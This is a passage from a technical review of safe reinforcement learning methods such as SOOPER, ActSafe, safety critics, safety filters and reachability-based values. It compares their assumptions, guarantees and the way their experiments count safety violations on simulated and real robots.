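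Experiments compared SOOPER with three other algorithms, all starting from the same prior policy and using the same kind of learned model. SAILR, which Wagener, Boots and Cheng introduced in 2021, is the most similar to SOOPER. It also hands over to a backup policy and ends training episodes when it does, but its designers have to choose the final reward by hand. Its guarantee depends on handovers becoming rare, and it provides no conditions that ensure this. CRPO and a primal-dual method, which adjusts a penalty on cost much as PPO-Lagrangian does, solve the constrained problem without guaranteeing safety during training.

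Each algorithm ran with five random seeds, and the experimenters estimated its cost by averaging over batches of 128 trajectories, which could hide a few episodes with very high costs. SOOPER stayed within the limit throughout training on all five tasks, and it improved on the prior policy at least as much as every competitor that also stayed within the limit. SAILR is the most informative of the three competitors because the other two don't try to be safe while learning. The learning curves also include a fourth competitor, a log-barrier method designed to keep every update within the constraint, and SOOPER did better than that method too.

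The prior policy can speed up learning as well as keep the agent safe. In a separate test, the point robot had to reach a goal half the usual size, using a prior policy trained on the larger goal. SOOPER learned this faster than SAILR, although SAILR's agent started from the same trained policy and was also safe. SAILR used a hand-written backup that simply brakes, which can prevent a collision but doesn't guide the agent to the goal. When the agents had to learn their own policies from scratch, neither method succeeded within 200 episodes.

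### Recorded data and camera images

An engineer without a simulator can train the prior policy on recordings. For a Safety Gym task, Wendl and colleagues fit a model to 2 million recorded transitions and trained a policy in that model, penalizing it for entering situations where the model was uncertain. Starting from this policy, SOOPER improved substantially while staying within the constraint and outperformed all the baselines. The results don't count any unsafe behavior that occurred while the recordings were made.

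Another experiment replaced the exact state of the cart and pole with the last three camera frames, each 64 by 64 pixels in greyscale. Predicting future images would be hard, so SOOPER's model predicted the compressed description that the prior policy's network had already learned to compute from them. The agent reached nearly optimal performance and kept the cart within its constraint. Its safety depended on the compressed description containing whatever the model needed to predict danger, which is more likely with one cart and one pole than in a cluttered scene.

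### A race car at 60 Hz

The hardest test used a real remote-controlled race car, which had to reach a goal behind three tyres. The agent chose its steering and throttle 60 times a second, with delays in both the controls and the motion-capture system that tracked the car. The prior policy came from a simulator. Over five runs, SOOPER roughly doubled the prior policy's reward, and the average cost stayed within the limit throughout training.

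The cost in this task is the car's kinetic energy while it is in contact with a tyre, plus a penalty for leaving the arena. Hitting a tyre at twice the speed therefore incurs four times the cost, and the budget can allow an occasional gentle touch. This suits a small car and soft obstacles but wouldn't suit a machine that has to avoid contact altogether.

The experimenters then repeated the test, replacing the simulator's policy with a prior policy trained on 25,000 real transitions, roughly ten minutes of driving. SOOPER again improved on the prior within the constraint. However, the simulator's policy had driven the car to collect those transitions, so this version still depended on a simulator. The car experiments show that SOOPER works on fast hardware, but they didn't compare it with other algorithms, so the evidence that it works better than others comes from simulation.

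### ActSafe: expanding first, earning later

SOOPER uses a single objective in response to earlier methods that explore in two stages. One of these, *ACTSAFE* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2025), keeps a set of policies that would be safe under every plausible model of the dynamics. In the first stage, the agent picks the safe policy expected to visit the most uncertain states, ignoring the task's reward. The new data rule out some of the plausible models, so more policies qualify as safe. In the second stage, the agent looks for the policy in the enlarged set that earns the most reward.

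ActSafe chooses its policy before the episode starts and has no fallback, so that policy must be safe for the whole episode. SOOPER can start with a policy that might be dangerous, because it can switch to a safe one partway through. This lets it collect some data earlier than ActSafe could.

ActSafe's theorem guarantees safety in every episode and, after the first stage, a policy nearly as good as the best one that gradual expansion can reach. The number of episodes required grows with the sixth power of the episode's length, so doubling the length multiplies it by at least 64. The theorem gives no lower bound on the reward the agent earns during the first stage, whereas SOOPER's regret bound includes the reward lost in every episode.

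With a Gaussian process as the model, ActSafe incurred no cost in ten episodes of exploration on a pendulum and on a cart-pole. A variant that relied on the model's mean prediction broke the constraints, which supports the use of pessimism in both methods. Pessimism also left ActSafe with less reward than the unsafe variant.

As and colleagues also tested a neural-network version on image-based Safety Gym tasks with ten seeds. It violated the constraints far less than three competing algorithms and earned slightly less reward than the best of them. On versions of the tasks that rewarded only success, it did much better than an agent that pursued reward alone, so visiting uncertain states helped with both the task and safety.

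Wendl and colleagues did not include ActSafe in their experiments, so only the theory supports the advantage of combining the two stages. The two methods also differ in when unsafe learning can happen. A randomly initialised network has no information about danger, so ActSafe's image-based agents had a warm-up of 200,000 steps in which they did not have to be safe. SOOPER needs no such period in the target task, but it needs a prior policy, and the one for its Safety Gym test with recorded data required ten times as many transitions.

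## What the methods share and where they differ

The main methods differ in what they store and how they use it. *Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) introduces SQRL, in which the agent first practises on a task where failures do no harm and learns a critic that estimates the probability of failure. In the target task, the critic rules out risky actions that the policy proposes.

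| Method | What it stores | Data it needs | Unsafe data? | How it chooses an action | Guarantee and main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-function prior | A Q-function of inferred penalties | Near-optimal Q-functions of several source tasks | Yes, in the source tasks | Usually redraws exploratory actions that score below average | A formula for the rate of unsafe exploration, for finitely many actions |
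| SQRL | A safety critic and a pretrained policy | A practice task | Yes, in practice | Samples from the policy, rejects risky actions | Failure probability below a threshold, if the critic is accurate |
| Recovery RL | A safety critic and a recovery policy | Recorded transitions | Yes | Switches to the recovery policy when risk is high | None |
| Conservative safety critic | A critic that overestimates risk | The agent's own experience | Yes | Samples up to 100 actions from the policy | A weak bound on failures, if the critic overestimates on average |
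| Linear safety layer | The effect of each actuator on a safety signal | Varied recorded actions | Not in principle | Moves to the nearest action predicted to be safe | None for a learned model |
| Receding-horizon critic | Five predictors of a fall | The robot's own runs | Yes | Moves the action along the critics' slope | None for a learned critic |
| Safe-support Q-learning | A safe policy and a Q-function | A safe controller or safe recordings | No | Only the safe policy acts during training | Safe training, if that policy never leaves the safe states |
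| SaGui | A guide policy | A source task with costs | Yes, for the guide | The guide takes over after an unsafe step | The guide stays within budget, if costs work the same way in both tasks |
| PI-SRL | Known states and a safe controller | Runs of the controller | No | The controller acts in unfamiliar states | None |
| SOOPER | A prior policy and a dynamics model | A simulator or recordings | Only for the prior policy | The prior policy takes over if forecast cost reaches the budget | Expected cost within budget, if the model is calibrated and the prior policy safe |

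A safety critic has to be trained on dangerous experience. An agent that starts from a safe policy doesn't need that experience, but someone has to supply the policy, and a policy trained in a simulator may have failed there thousands of times. The guarantees also depend on the quality of the prior the agent starts with. Checking on the real machine that a critic is accurate or that a policy is safe would mean taking some of the risks the prior is supposed to prevent.

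### Sampling with many actuators

Karimpanal and colleagues replace a continuous range of actions with 100 uniform samples, which is usually adequate for a robot with two actuators. Suppose an action is safe only if every actuator stays within a certain 20% of its range. With $d$ actuators, the safe share of the action space is $0.2^d$, and the chance that all 100 samples miss it is

$$\left(1 - 0.2^d\right)^{100}$$

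| Actuators | Safe share | Chance that 100 samples all miss | Samples for a 95% chance of a hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4% | 1.7% | 74 |
| 4 | 0.16% | 85% | 1,871 |
| 7 | 0.0013% | 99.9% | 234,000 |
| 12 | 0.0000004% | Almost 100% | 730 million |

Arms with seven joints and four-legged robots with twelve motors are common. The example is pessimistic, since danger often depends on only a few actuators. If only the forward speed matters near a wall, the share of actions that are safe stays at 20% however many other actuators the robot has.

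SQRL and the conservative critic sample from the agent's own policy instead. If 10% of the policy's proposals are safe, the chance that 100 proposals are all unsafe is $0.9^{100}$, or about 0.003%, regardless of the number of actuators. Both methods also train the policy to avoid risk, so the share of safe proposals should grow. But sampling helps little if the policy starts a new task with a strong preference for dangerous actions. If only one proposal in a thousand is safe, 100 proposals will all be unsafe about 90% of the time.

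A critic can overestimate the risk of an action if its estimate is based on what a poor policy would do next. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore train their critic on new runs in which it already filters the agent's actions, rather than on all of the agent's past experience.

### Safe actions on both sides of an obstacle

A robot can often pass an obstacle on the left or on the right, but not by taking the average of the two. Suppose steering below −0.4 or above +0.4 avoids the obstacle and anything in between hits it. Half of the recorded runs steer at −0.6 and half at +0.6, so all of the training data are safe. The Gaussian policy that best fits these data has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.6. Its mean action hits the obstacle, and so do about half of its samples. A Gaussian centred on +0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.1 would hit the obstacle only 2% of the time, but it would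 almost never go left.

More flexible policies can have a similar problem. *Action Hallucination in Generative Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) considers policies that turn random noise into actions through a continuous function. Such a policy cannot give probability to safe actions on both sides without also giving some to the unsafe actions between them.

Removing the randomness does not help either. In *Policy Bifurcation in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Zou, Lyu and colleagues (2024) study policies whose actions change continuously with the state, as a neural network's output normally does. If such a policy steers a car left around an obstacle when it starts on the left of the road, and right when it starts on the right, it must steer straight ahead from some point in between. They prove that if the possible starting states surround an obstacle and the goal region does not, no continuous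 policy is safe from every start. In other cases, a continuous policy can stay safe by always passing on the same side, though this makes the route longer.

In Zou and colleagues' simulations, the dangerous starting positions formed a band less than a centimetre wide, and the training curves showed no sign of a problem. If a test draws 100 starting positions uniformly at random from a two-metre range, there is a 61% chance that none falls within a one-centimetre band. A real mobile robot with a continuous policy collided when it started in the middle. Their remedy is a policy that outputs several Gaussians and follows the mean of the one with the greatest weight, so its action can jump from left to right. With this policy, the robot avoided the obstacle from every position they tried.

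The linear safety layer fails differently. When the obstacle is straight ahead, steering left or right reduces the danger equally. A straight line fitted to such data has a slope of zero, so the model predicts that steering makes no difference, and the layer can only slow the robot down.

Even a correction that always preserves safety can leave a robot stuck. In *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies*, Jun and Joa (2026) simulated a car with learned policies for four parking spaces and put a wall in front of the spaces the policies initially favored. With a filter that corrected only the most likely route, the car stopped safely at the wall and never parked in 50 attempts. Their filter searches for a safe trajectory that is likely under the whole mixture of routes, so the car can switch to the other side. In 100 scenarios, half with the wall, the car parked 98 times when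 the filter planned one second ahead and 99 times when it planned two seconds ahead, without a collision. However, the filter had an exact model of the car and the obstacles.

Rejection sampling can handle separate groups of safe actions because the critic scores each action individually. It works less well with many actuators, a case that a correction formula handles easily.

### Failure probability, expected cost and worst margin

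Methods also differ in which quantity they keep low. The next table applies three measures to made-up robots that pass a hazard once per episode. The margin is the robot's distance to the hazard's edge, and is negative when the robot is inside the hazard.

| Behaviour | Failure probability | Expected cost | Worst margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always passes 0.1 m away | 0% | 0 | 0.1 m |
| Always clips the edge for one step, 0.01 m deep | 100% | 1 | −0.01 m |
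| Usually stays 1 m away, but in one episode in 100 spends 200 steps 0.3 m deep | 1% | 2 | −0.3 m |

The last robot ranks above the one that clips the edge on failure probability, but below it on the other two measures. Expected cost suits a hazard that does more damage the longer the robot stays in it.

The worst margin comes from Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a branch of control theory. *CrossSafe* (2026) defines the value of a state as the smallest margin on the trajectory that follows, under the policy that keeps this as large as possible. If $h(s)$ is the margin in state $s$ and $s'$ the state that follows action $a$, then

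$$V(s) = \min\Big\{h(s),\; \max_a V(s')\Big\}$$

Suppose a car brakes as hard as it can, and its margins from the wall are 3.0, 1.2, 0.4 and 0.4 m. Each state's value is the smallest margin from that point on, so all four have a value of 0.4. If the car were faster and the last margin were −0.2, all four would have a value of −0.2. The sign shows whether a crash is avoidable, and a distant crash counts as much as an imminent one. With continuous actions, an actor network can learn to choose the action with the highest value, as in SAC.

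However, the equation has more than one solution. If no margin is below −5, then $V = -5$ in every state also satisfies it, so an agent could learn a useless value function without any error to correct. The usual remedy, as Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *λ-Reachability*, explain, is to discount:

$$V(s) = (1-\gamma)\,h(s) + \gamma \min\Big\{h(s),\; \max_a V(s')\Big\}$$

The discounted equation has a single solution, but discounting can move the boundary between safe and doomed states. Suppose the margin is now 1.0 and every action leads to a state worth −0.1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the value is $0.1 - 0.09 = 0.01$, so the doomed state looks safe. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the value is −0.089, which is correctly negative. Engineers therefore raise $\gamma$ towards 1 during training. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) proposes a form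 of discounting that keeps the boundary in place. Chen and colleagues instead let the agent look a random number of steps ahead and use the worst margin it observes. On simulated and real humanoid robots, this predicted both the boundary and the margin more accurately than one-step discounted learning.

A worst margin depends only on the worst moment. The survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that an agent may incur any number of smaller costs without changing the margin's value. Like the linear safety layer, this measure needs a graded signal such as distance.

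### A safety filter from ordinary Q-learning

With a suitable reward, an ordinary Q-function can also separate recoverable states from doomed ones. In *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter* by Sue, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), the agent earns between 0 and 1 for each safe step, and more when it is farther from danger. Entering an unsafe state at step $t$ ends the episode with a reward of

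$$-\frac{1}{\gamma^t(1-\gamma)}$$

The penalty grows with time to cancel the effect of discounting. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and an unavoidable crash 100 steps after the start, a fixed penalty of 100 would count for only 36.6 at the start. The steps before the crash could earn up to 63.4, so the starting state could have a positive value. With the growing penalty, the crash counts for the full 100 and the value is at most −36.6. A threshold of zero then separates states where a crash is unavoidable from those where it can be avoided. The filter allows any action whose Q-value is above the threshold and otherwise substitutes the action with the highest Q-value.

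Sue and colleagues prove that this keeps a recoverable agent safe if the Q-function is exact. A learned Q-function is inexact, and the growing penalty makes learning harder because a crash at step 500 is penalized by about 15,000. They therefore raise the threshold until the filter works, to about 67 for a simulated car and 90 for a soft robotic limb. The filtered car was safe in every test episode over ten runs, with an average return of 7.1, while the unfiltered policy averaged 46.4 but was safe in fewer than 2% of episodes.

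Raising the threshold does not necessarily require more clearance, because the Q-value adds up safety over the whole future and one very close pass hardly lowers it. A worst-margin value would fall to the margin of that close pass.

### Generalising from one state to another

No agent visits every state of a continuous space, so it has to judge new states by their similarity to known ones. A neural network learns its own notion of similarity, which can cope with camera images and large datasets but is hard to inspect. A Gaussian process uses a kernel, a formula that someone chooses in advance. A common one is

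$$k(x,z) = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x-z \rVert^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

where the lengthscale $\ell$ sets how far a measurement is informative. Suppose a robot measures the danger at one spot exactly. One metre away, its uncertainty is still 99% of what it was before if $\ell$ is 0.5 m, but only 47% if $\ell$ is 2 m. With the longer lengthscale the robot explores faster, and it may be confident about ground that hides a narrow crater.

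*Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) uses such a model to guide a robot across unknown terrain. The robot starts in a small safe area and measures the danger level as it goes. It treats a place as safe only if the predicted danger plus a multiple of the uncertainty is below a limit. Because its moves are noisy, it applies this test to all the places where it might end up, not just the intended one. The prior consists of the kernel, the starting area and knowledge of how noisy the moves are, so the robot needs no data from earlier failures.

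In simulations with continuous positions, the robot entered a dangerous place in 6.8% of 425 trials and reached the goal in 70%. With an earlier method that ignored the noise, those rates were 49.8% and 42%. Gradually relaxing the safety test whenever the robot got stuck raised its success rate to 88% and its violation rate to 9.9%. Shinde and colleagues attribute most of the remaining failures to poorly chosen model parameters. The robot had only four moves to choose from, so the experiment does not test continuous actions.

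The choice of coordinates matters as much as the kernel. In another experiment, a robot arm had to push past containers without tipping them over. Shinde and colleagues described the arm's position relative to each container, so that old measurements remained useful after the container moved. A neural network would also benefit from relative coordinates.

Gaussian processes become slow with large datasets, since doubling the number of measurements multiplies the computation by eight. Wendl and colleagues use a kernel in SOOPER's theory to limit how complicated the dynamics can be, and a set of neural networks in the experiments. The networks make the method practical for larger problems but, unlike a kernel, don't explicitly define which states count as similar.

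### What the experiments count

The published safety results are hard to compare, because the experiments count different things.

| Method | Measure of safety | Violations left out | Runs per test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-function prior | Collisions or cost in the target task | Source tasks | 3 to 15 |
| Recovery RL | Successes relative to violations in the target task | Recorded data | 10 simulated, 3 physical |
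| Conservative safety critic | Failures throughout training | None in the main tests | 4 |
| Linear safety layer | Evaluation episodes that end in a violation | Pretraining and noisy training episodes | 10 |
| Safe-support Q-learning | Pole angles under the learned policies | Data collection by the prior policy | 5 |
| SaGui | Cost per episode in the target task | Training of the guide | 10 |
| SOOPER | Highest average cost during the target task | Training of the prior policy | 5 |
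| Q-learning safety filter | Share of test episodes without a violation | All of training | 10 |

The conservative critic looks worse than it should in such a comparison, because its results include the failures it learned from. The Q-learning filter's perfect score, by contrast, does not measure safety during learning. Neither do the near-zero violations in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* by Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), which combines a worst-margin value with the task reward and measures violations only at test time.

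Whether a test records zero failures also depends on the number of episodes. A policy with a 1% chance of failing in each episode has a 37% chance of completing 100 episodes without a failure.

Competing methods do not always receive the same information. PPO-Lagrangian had a cost signal that Karimpanal and colleagues' agent lacked, and Lim and colleagues compared their method only with algorithms that were not designed for safety. The tests of Recovery RL and SOOPER are more informative because most of Recovery RL's competitors and all of SOOPER's started with the same prior knowledge.

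Results on the same benchmark are not always comparable. In the comparison of Recovery RL with the dead-end method, each Safety Gym episode ended at the first violation, so a robot that would have spent 50 steps in a hazard counts as having one violation instead of a cost of 50.

Most of these comparisons come from the designers of one of the competing methods. The 2022 test by Zhang and colleagues compared the linear safety layer, Recovery RL and a Lagrangian method more fairly, although the danger signal it used put the safety layer at a disadvantage. The test also predates SOOPER and safe-support Q-learning. SOOPER's experiments do not include Recovery RL or a safety layer, so they cannot show whether a prior policy protects an agent better than a safety critic does.
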